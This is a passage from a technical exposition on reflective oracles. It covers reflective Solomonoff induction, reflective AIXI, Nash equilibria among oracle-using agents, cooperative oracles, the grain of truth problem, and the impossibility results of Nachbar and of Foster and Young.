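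$$\frac{\sum_{t \leq n} w(q_t)(x_t - q_t)}{\sum_{t \leq n} w(q_t)} \;\longrightarrow\; 0$$

The proof shows that a persistent bias would let another hypothesis keep gaining on the predictor. Suppose the predictor keeps forecasting 0.3, but 40% of the bits turn out to be 1. A hypothesis that raises these forecasts to 0.384 gains about 0.032 bits on the predictor per forecast on average. After about 3,100 forecasts, it is 100 bits ahead, and its lead keeps growing. But because the hypothesis is computable from the predictor's forecasts, dominance limits its lead to a fixed number of bits, so the bias can't persist.

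The weights can't have sharp cutoffs. On a contrary stream, every bit with a forecast above 1/2 is 0 and every other bit is 1, so a test that splits the forecasts at exactly 1/2 will always show a bias. A gradual weight function gives forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5001 nearly the same weight, so the errors on either side of 1/2 offset each other.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) proves related results for logical inductors, which are computable procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. In general, it shows only that a logical inductor's weighted average error comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. The error may grow again in between, because the answers can arrive long after the forecasts. In the paper's example, the statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a hard-to-compute digit of π determines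 whether all the statements in a group are true or all are false. A reasonable forecaster gives each statement a probability of 50%, but the proportion that are true keeps swinging because each new group outnumbers all the earlier ones combined.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove convergence when a fast program can determine the earlier answers before the next forecast is due. The reflective predictor always has this feedback, because it receives each bit before forecasting the next. Its stronger guarantee therefore doesn't show that it would do better when answers are delayed. It also needs an uncomputable oracle, which a logical inductor does not.

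### Recovering every hypothesis from the forecasts

The comparison arguments rely on every measure computable from the predictor's forecasts being in the reflective class. Kusum also asks whether, conversely, a machine that sees only the forecasts, without the oracle, can compute every measure in the class. Dominance alone doesn't guarantee that it can. For any measure P that gives every string positive probability, there is a measure Q whose probabilities are always within a factor of 2 of P's, but which no machine can compute from P's forecasts.

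Kusum proved that some dominant predictor in the class does allow this, by storing the hypotheses in its forecasts. Each pair of a machine and a history has its own number $n$, and $p$ is the machine's completed probability of outputting 1 after that history. After $n-1$ ones followed by a zero, the new predictor gives the next bit probability $(1+p)/3$ of being 1, which encodes $p$. All its other forecasts match those of the standard predictor.

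For example, if $p$ is 0.6, the stored forecast is about 0.533, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers 0.6. Any stream passes through at most one altered history, the one that ends with its first 0. The stored forecasts are all between 1/3 and 2/3, so the new predictor's total log loss exceeds the standard one's by at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, and the new predictor still dominates the class.

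To recover a hypothesis, a machine must read what the predictor would forecast after histories that may never occur, so the predictor's forecasts on one stream aren't enough. It is still unknown whether the standard predictor's forecasts also suffice to compute every hypothesis in the class, or whether some dominant predictor in the class lacks this property.

### Forecasting in a world outside the class

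These results make the reflective predictor useful in worlds it can't model completely. Suppose an exchange doesn't allow a share price to move by more than 10% in a day. The predictor can learn this rule even if prices depend on a trader who has a more powerful oracle and whose behavior no hypothesis in the class describes. The trader can't prevent this by reacting to the predictor's forecasts.

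A price takes several bits to write down, so Kusum extends the interval theorem to events that concern the next $m$ bits. The bound on the squared errors becomes

$$m\,(K+\lceil \log_2 m\rceil + C)\ln 2$$

where $K$ is now the length of the shortest description of $m$, the events and the limits on their probabilities. If $K+C$ is again 100 bits and $m$ is 10, the expected number of misses greater than 0.1 is at most about 36,000, compared with 3,470 for single bits. The theorem covers any fixed number of future bits, but not events with no deadline, such as a price eventually doubling. The rule must also hold without exception, although it can allow for exceptions by setting wider limits.

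An incomplete model may leave out what an agent needs to make a decision. Suppose the model implies only that a gamble pays 1 point with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the alternative is a certain 0.6 points. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 both satisfy the model but favor different choices. Calibration makes such forecasts right on average, but it doesn't ensure that the forecast for this gamble is close to the true probability. The guarantees also apply only to the stream that occurs, while an agent choosing between two actions needs to know what would have followed the one it rejects.

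## Choosing actions: reflective AIXI and Nash equilibrium

An agent choosing between two actions has to compare what would happen after each, although it will take only one. In their 2015 game theory paper, Fallenstein and colleagues showed that an agent can make this comparison with a single oracle query. When several such agents share a world, their behavior is a Nash equilibrium.

### A decision with one query

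Suppose an agent can take action 0 or action 1. It models the world with a program $W$, where $W(a)$ simulates what would happen if the agent took action $a$ and returns an outcome. The simulation may involve chance. $W$ can also represent the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in by first drawing a hypothesis at random according to the agent's beliefs. A utility function $u$ assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1.

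The comparison machine $E$ runs $W(0)$ and $W(1)$ once each, then outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(W(1)) - u(W(0)) + 1}{2}$$

and otherwise outputs 0. Adding 1 and halving turns the difference, which is between −1 and 1, into a probability. Let $U(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$. Averaged over everything that might happen in the two simulations, the probability that $E$ outputs 1 is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(U(1) - U(0))$. This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent therefore queries the oracle about $E$ at threshold 1/2 and uses the reply as its action:

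$$A^O() = O(E, 1/2)$$

In the paper's example, action 0 pays \$20 and action 1 pays \$15. If the utilities of these outcomes are 0.8 and 0.6, $E$ outputs 1 with probability $(0.6 - 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4$. The oracle returns 0, so the agent takes the \$20.

The agent asks the oracle about $E$ and never runs $E$ itself. If the two utilities differ, the oracle's reply is certain, however small the difference is. If the agent instead estimated the probability by running $E$ many times, small differences would be hard to detect. For a difference of one millionth, it would need about a trillion runs to bring the sampling error down to the size of the difference.

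Because each agent makes one query and halts, $W$ can contain other agents of the same kind, and a simulation that contains them can still halt. Agents that simulated one another would never finish.

If the two actions are equally good, $E$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may give either reply. Either action is then optimal, so the agent doesn't need to detect the tie, which no machine can reliably do.

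An agent with $k > 2$ actions uses the oracle to compare action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on, which takes $k-1$ queries. Each winner is at least as good as every action considered so far, so the final winner is optimal no matter how the oracle breaks ties.

This procedure implements causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by the consequences it causes. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a robot in a world that follows simple computable laws. To evaluate an action, the robot's model replaces the output of the robot's decision-making component with 0 or 1 and leaves everything else unchanged. If the world also contains an exact copy of the robot, the copy still acts on its own query, whichever number the model substitutes. Under evidential decision theory, the robot's action would count as evidence about what the copy does. The paper assumes that the agent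 already has the model $W$ and knows where in the world its action takes effect, since the oracle provides neither.

### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI extends this procedure to an endless series of actions and percepts. Its hypotheses are machines that read the history and the latest action, then output a percept. The oracle completes each machine's output probabilities, so there is always a next percept. Reflective AIXI uses the predictor $\xi$ from the section on reflective Solomonoff induction, except that $\xi$ now receives the actions as inputs and predicts only the percepts. It chooses the actions that maximise expected reward under $\xi$.

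Let rewards be between 0 and 1, let $\gamma_t$ be the weight on the reward of turn $t$, and let $\Gamma_t$ be the sum of all weights from turn $t$ onwards. In an environment $\nu$, the value of taking action $a_t$ after history $h$, and acting optimally from then on, is

$$V^*_\nu(h a_t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \lim_{m \to \infty} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k\right] \prod_{j=t}^{m} \nu(e_j \mid h_j a_j)$$

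Here $e_j$ is the percept on turn $j$, which includes the reward $r_j$, and $h_j$ is the history before that turn. As in the formula for AIXI, the sums average over percepts and the maximums are over actions. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

A machine with the oracle can compute this value to any precision, provided it can do the same for $\Gamma_t$. For a fixed final turn $m$, the formula involves finitely many histories, and the machine can find each probability by binary search. Ignoring all rewards after turn $m$ changes the value by at most $\Gamma_{m+1}/\Gamma_t$. If $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, for example, 44 turns are enough to compute the value to within 0.01. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per turn, 44 turns have about $3 \times 10^{26}$ possible histories, so the result concerns what is computable in principle.

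An agent could stop here, take the action with the higher estimated value, and come within a small margin of the best. It needs one more query to be exactly optimal. Wyeth and colleagues define a machine $T$ that outputs action $\alpha$ with probability

$$\frac{V^*_\nu(h\alpha) - V^*_\nu(h\beta) + 1}{2}$$

and otherwise outputs action $\beta$. $T$ can do this because it can compute the probability to any precision. The agent asks the oracle whether $T$ outputs $\alpha$ with probability above 1/2, and takes $\alpha$ if the reply is 1 and $\beta$ if it is 0. If the values are 0.52 and 0.50, $T$ outputs $\alpha$ with probability 0.51, so the agent always takes $\alpha$. If they are equal, either action is optimal.

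If a machine with the oracle can compute an environment's percept probabilities to any precision, then some optimal policy for that environment is rO-computable. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stated a version of this result in 2015, and Leike and colleagues proved it in 2016. Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic optimal policy also exists, but is typically not rO-computable. A machine can't detect when actions are tied in value, so it has to let the oracle break ties, possibly at random.

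Since $\xi$ is one of the environments the theorem covers, reflective AIXI is itself an oracle machine. Its hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. If the true environment is in the class, dominance also ensures that, whatever policy the agent follows, the value $\xi$ assigns to continuing with that policy converges to the true value with probability 1. There is no such guarantee for policies the agent doesn't follow.

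Standard AIXI is not limit-computable. Leike and Hutter proved an upper bound that places it three levels up the hierarchy of halting oracles, or two if its value doesn't depend on the percepts continuing forever. Reflective AIXI avoids both sources of difficulty they identified, because completed environments always produce another percept and the oracle breaks ties. If the oracle is limit-computable, the probability of each action is therefore limit-computable too, which is one level up the hierarchy.

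Reflective AIXI doesn't provide an easier way to compute ordinary AIXI, because the two agents consider different hypotheses. Ordinary AIXI considers all lower semicomputable semimeasures, while reflective AIXI considers the completions of oracle machines.

### Several agents in one world

Now suppose a world contains $n$ agents, each with two actions. A program $F(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ returns the outcome of their actions, and each agent $i$ has its own utility function $u_i$. To evaluate an action, agent $i$'s model puts that action into $F$ and runs the other agents' code to get their actions. This gives each agent its own comparison machine $E_i$, and agent $i$ takes the action $O(E_i, 1/2)$. Quining lets the machines refer to one another's code. Running another agent's code takes only one oracle query, so every $E_i$ halts if $F$ does.

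Let $s_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ takes action 1. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the strategies $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ are a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflection conditions for the $n$ queries $(E_i, 1/2)$.

To prove this, let $U_i(a)$ be agent $i$'s expected utility from action $a$ when the others play their strategies. The machine $E_i$ outputs 1 with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(U_i(1) - U_i(0))$. In a Nash equilibrium, an agent gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected utility. There are three cases:

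| Expected utilities | Nash equilibrium requires | Reflection requires |
|---|---|---|
| $U_i(1) > U_i(0)$ | $s_i = 1$ | $O(E_i, 1/2) = 1$ |
| $U_i(1) < U_i(0)$ | $s_i = 0$ | $O(E_i, 1/2) = 0$ |
| $U_i(1) = U_i(0)$ | Any $s_i$ | Any $O(E_i, 1/2)$ |

The agents are defined so that $s_i$ equals $O(E_i, 1/2)$, which makes the two sets of requirements identical. The proof also relies on each oracle call using fresh randomness, so that the agents' actions are independent, as they are in a Nash equilibrium.

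The agents' models treat other players like any other part of the world, and the agents don't try to find an equilibrium. Classical game theory, by contrast, starts with a list of players, even though real players are physical objects like any others. *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, describes the result as a foundation for game theory "in which players aren't special".

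### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Two deterministic players can't both predict each other and respond optimally. If player 1 is going to choose heads, player 2 will choose tails, but then player 1 should have chosen tails.

For reflective agents, let action 1 be heads, let winning have utility 1 and losing utility 0, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. Player 1 expects utility $y$ from heads and $1-y$ from tails, so $E_1$ outputs 1 with probability

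$$\frac{y - (1-y) + 1}{2} = y$$

Similarly, $E_2$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $y$ were above 1/2, the oracle would make player 1 choose heads every time. $E_2$ would then never output 1, so player 2 would always choose tails, and $y$ would be 0. If $y$ were below 1/2, player 1 would always choose tails, player 2 would always choose heads, and $y$ would be 1. So $y$ must be 1/2. This requires the oracle to randomise about $E_2$, which it may do only if $1-x$ is also 1/2. Both players therefore choose heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium. Neither player's code contains a coin flip, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

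The probabilities change if the payoffs are unequal. Suppose player 1 gets utility 1 for matching on heads but only 0.5 for matching on tails. $E_1$ then outputs 1 with probability $0.25 + 0.75y$, which equals 1/2 when $y = 1/3$. Player 2 now chooses heads a third of the time, while player 1 still chooses heads half the time. Since $E_2$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, the condition on the query about $E_2$ would allow any reply probability, but only 1/3 keeps player 1 indifferent.

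Fallenstein and colleagues compare the reflection conditions to self-ratification, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss in connection with causal decision theory. An action is self-ratifying if it is still the best choice once the agent takes into account the evidence that it will choose that action. In matching pennies against an opponent who predicts accurately, choosing heads is evidence that the opponent has predicted heads and will choose tails, so flipping a fair coin is self-ratifying but choosing heads is not.

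### Games that last many turns

In their July 2015 talk, Fallenstein and colleagues said a reflective AIXI that learns its world contains others like it will "roughly" play a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues prove an exact result for agents that already know the game and one another's code.

In this setting, all $n$ players act at the same time on each turn, and the game then sends each player a percept. The percepts may depend on everything that has happened so far, but each player sees only its own actions and percepts. From player $i$'s point of view, the game and the other players together form a single environment. Given machines for the game and the other players' strategies, one can build a machine that computes this environment's percept probabilities to any precision by averaging over everything player $i$ can't see. The theorem about optimal policies then gives player $i$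 an optimal reply.

Each player's optimal reply depends on the strategies of the others, which are also optimal replies. Quining resolves this circularity by giving each player's program the code of all the players, including its own. The program constructs its environment from that code and makes the queries needed to choose an optimal action. It finds the other players' action probabilities with the oracle instead of running their code, so every step halts. Each player's strategy is therefore an optimal reply to the others, and together these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

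The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, which means that the players' strategies remain optimal after histories that never occur. Suppose player 1 offers player 2 either 10% or 50% of a prize, and both get nothing if player 2 refuses. In one Nash equilibrium, player 2 would refuse 10%, so player 1 offers 50%. But if player 1 did offer 10%, player 2 would do better by accepting. If utility equals the share received, a reflective player 2 offered 10% uses a comparison machine that favors accepting with probability $(0.1 - 0 + 1)/2 = 0.55$, so it accepts. Player 1 knows this and offers 10%.

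Leike and colleagues had stated a similar theorem in 2016. If the oracle is limit-computable, the equilibrium strategies for any computable game are too. The game doesn't have to repeat, have finitely many states or let players recover from their mistakes.

### The oracle selects the equilibrium

Many games have several equilibria, and the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get utility 1 if they both choose 1, and 0.2 if they both choose 0. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Each agent's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability $0.4 + 0.6y$, where $y$ is the probability that the other agent chooses 1. Three sets of replies are consistent:

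| Oracle's replies to both agents | Expected utility of each agent |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 with probability 1/6 | About 0.17 |

With an oracle that always replies 0, both agents get 0.2 when they could have had 1. Each correctly predicts that the other will choose 0, and neither can gain by switching alone. With the third kind of oracle, their choices differ 28% of the time. The agents share the oracle's probabilities but not its individual replies, so they can't use it as a coin flip that both of them see.

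For any Nash equilibrium of such a one-round game with rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle with which the agents play that equilibrium. To construct it, we set the oracle's replies about the comparison machines to the equilibrium probabilities. The earlier fixed-point proof then gives consistent replies to all other queries. The replies we set also satisfy the reflection conditions, because the strategies are an equilibrium. Two oracles that differ on unrelated queries can produce the same equilibrium, so the one-to-one correspondence jessicata describes between oracles and equilibria holds only for the replies that affect the game.

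### Cooperative oracles

One response, proposed by Garrabrant (2017) in *Cooperative Oracles*, is to choose an oracle that is, roughly, Pareto optimal for the agents involved. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off. In the game above, such an oracle would always reply 1.

A cooperative oracle must still answer truthfully, and the agents follow their code, so the oracle can only choose among answers that are already consistent. Having this choice doesn't help the agents described so far in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting then gains a player 0.3 whatever the other does. If action 1 is defecting, each comparison machine outputs 1 with probability 0.65, so every reflective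 oracle makes both players defect.

Garrabrant's example therefore uses different agents, each of which cooperates with the same probability as the other. They can do this by using the oracle to sample from each other's output distributions. Any shared probability $c$ is then consistent and gives each player an expected utility of $0.3 + 0.4c$. A cooperative oracle would choose $c = 1$, so that both always cooperate.

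This cooperation is fragile. If one agent matches its opponent's probability of cooperating, while the opponent cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower than the first agent's (but never below 0), the only consistent outcome is that both always defect. The forum post *reflective oracles and superationality* also considers whether agents with reflective oracles can do better than Nash equilibrium.

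If every machine counted as an agent, ordinary Pareto optimality would not narrow down the choice of oracle, because every oracle would be Pareto optimal. For each machine, there is another with the opposite utility function, so any change that helps one hurts the other.

Garrabrant solves this by counting only the agents on which a computation depends. One program depends on another if it queries the oracle about it, directly or through a chain of other programs. If a third party wants both prisoners to defect, its wishes don't count, because the prisoners never query the oracle about it. Garrabrant calls this definition of dependence "clunky" and expects better definitions to lead to better cooperative oracles.

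Pareto optimality also does not always determine a single outcome. If one agent prefers that both choose 0 and the other prefers that both choose 1, either outcome may be Pareto optimal. Garrabrant planned to study bargaining in which each agent specifies what it considers fair and the oracle finds a consistent result, but left open how an agent should decide what is fair.

Garrabrant later stopped working on the series. Another forum post, *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, notes that the results on cooperative oracles use a different mathematical setting from the usual results on reflective oracles. Its author moved the existence proof part of the way to the usual setting, but had difficulty with a further step. Even if cooperative oracles exist in that setting, nothing in the search described earlier for a limit-computable oracle favors them.

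### Sharing an oracle

The equilibrium results also require all the agents to use the same oracle. In the game with utilities of 1 and 0.2, suppose agent 1's oracle always replies 1 and agent 2's always replies 0. Agent 1 chooses 1, agent 2 chooses 0, and both get a utility of 0. Each oracle is reflective, but it describes only machines that use it. Agent 1's oracle correctly describes what agent 2 would do with that oracle, but agent 2 uses a different one and acts differently.

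*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a single reflective oracle supports universal predictors with different priors, so agents that share an oracle can model one another even if they start with different beliefs. They only need to agree on the oracle's replies, but those replies include arbitrary choices between equilibria and the probabilities the oracle fills in for machines that never halt.

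Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and say it is hard to see how to justify it. They do think it is reasonable for people to model each other as having roughly equal computing power. People also have limited time, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of where it stops. But this doesn't explain why two people would stop in the same place. More speculatively, Wyeth and colleagues suggest that members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might share an oracle.

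The assumption is more natural when an agent models itself. Wyeth and colleagues argue that it makes sense for one agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about its own behavior and about its environment. The environment only has to belong to the reflective class, which includes every computable environment, and doesn't have to use the oracle itself. The oracle can then be just a part of the agent's reasoning, and no one else has to agree with its replies.

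Even players who share an oracle may have no reason to play an equilibrium if they don't know each other's strategies. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a player whose opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock in similar games. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, but this player might sensibly choose paper.

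## Agents that learn each other's strategies

A player who doesn't know its opponents' strategies can start with a prior over them, update it by Bayes' rule during play, and choose the best action given its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who do this while repeating the same game forever end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Each player must know its own payoffs and see everyone's actions, but it need not know the other players' payoffs. The proof also requires each prior to give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, a condition known as a grain of truth.

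This condition is hard to satisfy because those strategies are best responses to beliefs. If every player considers the same class of strategies, but the best response to such beliefs lies outside the class, each player plays a strategy that the others have ruled out. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

The strategies of a single Nash equilibrium form such a class, but the players then have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy positive probability.

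### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Leike and colleagues use, a player receives the following on each turn:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3/4 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 1/4 |

The class consists of grim-trigger strategies. The strategy $g_t$ cooperates before turn $t$ and defects from then on, but if the opponent defects earlier, $g_t$ defects from the next turn on. The strategy $g_\infty$ never defects first.

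Whatever prior a player has over this class, one of its best responses is also in the class. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Until then, the only possible history is unbroken cooperation, so the player only has to decide when to defect first, and every possible decision corresponds to some $g_t$.

For example, suppose each turn's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous turn's. A player who is sure that its opponent plays $g_{10}$ does best to defect on turn 9. Suppose instead that the player gives probability $c$ to $g_\infty$ and $1-c$ to $g_{10}$. From turn 9 onward, defecting on that turn gives a total discounted reward of $1 + 0.25 \times 9 = 3.25$. Never defecting first gives 7.5 against $g_\infty$ and 2.775 against $g_{10}$. The player therefore never defects first if $c$ is above about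 0.1, and otherwise plays $g_9$.

If both players reason this way, each has a grain of truth about the other. Either they cooperate forever, or at some point both start to defect and never stop.

Leike and colleagues point out that the class no longer always contains a player's best response if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. A player who has defected might then want to cooperate again, to find out whether its opponent forgives. No grim-trigger strategy does this, and tit-for-tat would not have defected first. Adding this forgiveness-testing strategy to the class may only create more best responses outside it.

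### The class of rO-computable strategies

Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem by using the class of all strategies that are rO-computable with one fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy, including tit-for-tat and all the grim triggers.

Applying the construction of the reflective predictor $\xi$ to strategies yields a strategy $\zeta$ that belongs to the class and dominates it. Each player believes that every opponent independently plays $\zeta$. This belief expresses ignorance, because acting as if the opponent plays $\zeta$ is like having a prior over all the strategies in the class, and is exactly equivalent if the prior weights sum to 1.

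The game and the copies of $\zeta$ together form an environment whose probabilities a machine with the oracle can compute to any precision. The previous section's theorem on optimal policies implies that some best response to this environment is rO-computable, so it is in the class. Since $\zeta$ dominates the class, every other player's beliefs give this best response positive weight. The argument applies to all players at once, so each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others.

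None of the agents needs to know that the others are Bayesian, or even that they are trying to maximise anything. The reflective predictor's error bounds also apply to each agent's forecasts of an opponent's actions.

### What the players converge to

Since the grain of truth condition holds, Wyeth and colleagues apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Suppose all players in a computable, infinitely repeated game respond optimally to the belief $\zeta$ about each opponent. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1, there is a turn after which they play $\varepsilon$-like an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

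In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, no player who knew the others' strategies could increase its expected discounted reward by more than $\varepsilon$. One set of strategies plays $\varepsilon$-like another if the two produce nearly the same distribution over future histories. More precisely, once we set aside some histories whose total probability is below $\varepsilon$ under each distribution, any event among the remaining histories has the same probability under both, to within a proportion $\varepsilon$.

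The theorem therefore covers only what the players actually do, not what they would do in situations that never arise. Suppose two players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each believes the other would punish a defection forever. If both are wrong, neither is playing a best response. But they behave exactly like two players who would carry out the punishment, and those two are in equilibrium. Norman (2022) notes in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that convergence to the set of exact equilibria can fail under this notion of closeness.

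In matching pennies, the theorem implies that each player's probability of choosing heads approaches 1/2. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. The randomness again comes from the oracle, which can keep the players exactly indifferent between heads and tails.

As a simplified example, suppose both players care only about the current turn. Each gives a weight of 0.8 to the other's true strategy and 0.2 to a hypothesis that the other chooses heads with probability 0.7. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. Player 1, who wants to match, expects player 2 to choose heads with probability $0.8y + 0.14$, and player 2, who wants to differ, expects player 1 to choose heads with probability $0.8x + 0.14$.

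If player 1's forecast were above 1/2, it would choose heads for certain. Player 2 would then forecast heads with probability 0.94 and choose tails, which would make player 1's forecast 0.14, a contradiction. A forecast below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. Both forecasts must therefore be 1/2, so $x = y = 0.45$. As the weight on the true strategies approaches 1, $x$ and $y$ approach 1/2.

### Nachbar's evil twins

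Before reflective oracles, several impossibility theorems suggested that no large class of strategies could contain the best responses of players whose beliefs cover that class. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many repeated games, if players optimise against sufficiently diverse beliefs, each chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it wouldn't play.

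Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, gives a simple example. Each player is certain that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability on every turn. If the prior over that probability is uniform and the opponent has chosen heads on three turns out of five, the forecast for heads is 4/7. A player who wants to match then chooses heads for certain. If the opponent then chooses tails a few more times, the player switches to tails for certain. Both players' beliefs are therefore false, because neither chooses heads with a fixed probability.

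The general theorem covers games in which the most a player can guarantee with one fixed action is less than the least it can get by responding optimally to a known strategy. In matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1, these amounts are 0 and 1/2. For such games, no class of strategies has all four of these properties:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict any opponent in the class.
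- **Caution and symmetry:** the class is closed under simple modifications, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- **Purity:** for every strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that only ever takes actions to which the original gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player has a nearly best response to its beliefs within the class.

In the proof, every strategy in the class has an "evil twin". If a player in matching pennies wants to match and uses a strategy $\pi$, then by purity there is a deterministic strategy $\pi'$ that takes only actions to which $\pi$ gives, say, more than a 10% chance. The twin always does the opposite of $\pi'$, and it is in the class by caution and symmetry. A player who faces the twin learns to predict it, and should then match it every time. But $\pi$ still mismatches more than 10% of the time, so it is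 not a best response. Therefore no strategy in the class is a best response to beliefs that allow the player to learn to predict all the twins.

The theorem still applies when programs can flip coins. Nachbar had already found the same inconsistency for strategies that randomized Turing machines can carry out. Purity holds for these strategies when there are two actions, because a program can estimate a strategy's probabilities to within 0.1 and take the action with the higher estimate. The original strategy takes that action at least 40% of the time.

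The reflective class lacks purity. A machine with the oracle can also estimate a strategy's probabilities, but the oracle's random replies can affect the estimate, so a machine that picks the likelier action may pick differently on different runs. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy with no suitable deterministic counterpart. It goes through a list of all machines $T_1, T_2, \ldots$, and on turn $t$ it asks the oracle whether $T_t$ would take action 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the reply. Each deterministic strategy in the class is some $T_t$, so the constructed strategy is certain to take a different action from it on turn $t$. When the constructed strategy reaches its own place in the list, it behaves like the liar machine and takes each action half the time.

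Purity is a technical condition, and giving it up seems a small loss. Nachbar also concludes more broadly that consistency requires some kind of equilibrium assumption in what the players consider possible, and that conclusion still holds here. The assumption is in the oracle, whose answers about all the players are mutually consistent before the game begins, rather than in the players' choice of hypotheses, since their beliefs cover every computable strategy. Whether this is a satisfying way around Nachbar's result depends mainly on how one views the assumption that the players share an oracle.

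Norman avoids the theorem in some games without using an oracle. An evil twin often harms itself as well as its target, so a player whose opponent also optimises does not need to learn the twin's behaviour. If only optimal play has to be learnable, Bayesian players can learn equilibria in many coordination games, where both players benefit from making the same choice. But in matching pennies the twin wins by harming its target, and the inconsistency remains for players who discount the future heavily. Reflective oracles therefore contribute most in games whose equilibria require randomising.

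### Foster and Young's perturbed payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, argue that players will almost never be exactly indifferent. In their example, A and B play matching pennies for snacks, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack. Suppose that after ten rounds B expects A to choose heads with probability 0.127. B will randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected utility:

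$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

There are only finitely many ten-round histories, so B can have only finitely many forecasts at this point. If B's utilities come from a continuous distribution, the probability that they satisfy the equation for any of these forecasts is 0. The same holds on every later turn, so players who care only about the current turn never randomise. But when both players choose deterministically in matching pennies, one of them would do better by switching, so they can't both be predicting well.

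Foster and Young extend this argument to players who plan ahead. For these players, good prediction would require both to be indifferent for many turns in a row. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Each payoff is perturbed once by a small random amount, and each player is told only its own payoffs. For almost all payoffs, it is then certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not approach equilibrium. This holds for any prior and any way of learning from observed actions. An outside observer might not notice the failure, because the overall frequencies of heads and tails can still approach their equilibrium values.

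Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real-valued payoffs. They add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to give two actions exactly equal values, as in the example with $x = y = 0.45$.

Both theorems are correct, but they apply to different payoffs. With a fixed oracle, there are only countably many histories, and each produces one forecast. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the players are never exactly indifferent, so Foster and Young's conclusion holds even for players who share a reflective oracle. The convergence theorem covers computable payoffs, which such a draw almost never produces. Every real number is computable with some reflective oracle, so one could choose the oracle after the payoffs are drawn, but the players' forecasts could then depend on payoffs they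 haven't observed, which Foster and Young rule out.

A better defense is that the impossibility depends on perfect optimisation. Suppose each player rounds its payoffs to computable values within 0.001 of their true values and then optimises exactly. The convergence theorem applies to the rounded game, and an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of that game is an $(\varepsilon + 0.002)$-Nash equilibrium of the original one. So players who ignore tiny payoff differences can approach equilibrium even though perfectly rational players can't. For any agent that stores its payoffs with finitely many digits, this defense is more convincing than the one against Nachbar's theorem.

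### Why Bayesian agents can fail in unknown games

So far the players have known which game they are playing. If they don't, a grain of truth is no longer enough, because a Bayes-optimal agent may never try the actions that would reveal its mistakes.

In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies. Player 1, who wants to match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. Player 2 always chooses heads. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the time and player 2 wins the rest. Either could win every time by changing its strategy, but neither knows that it is playing matching pennies or that it has an opponent. Each has a prior under which any departure from its current behavior will very probably lead to "hell", an environment that gives zero reward forever.

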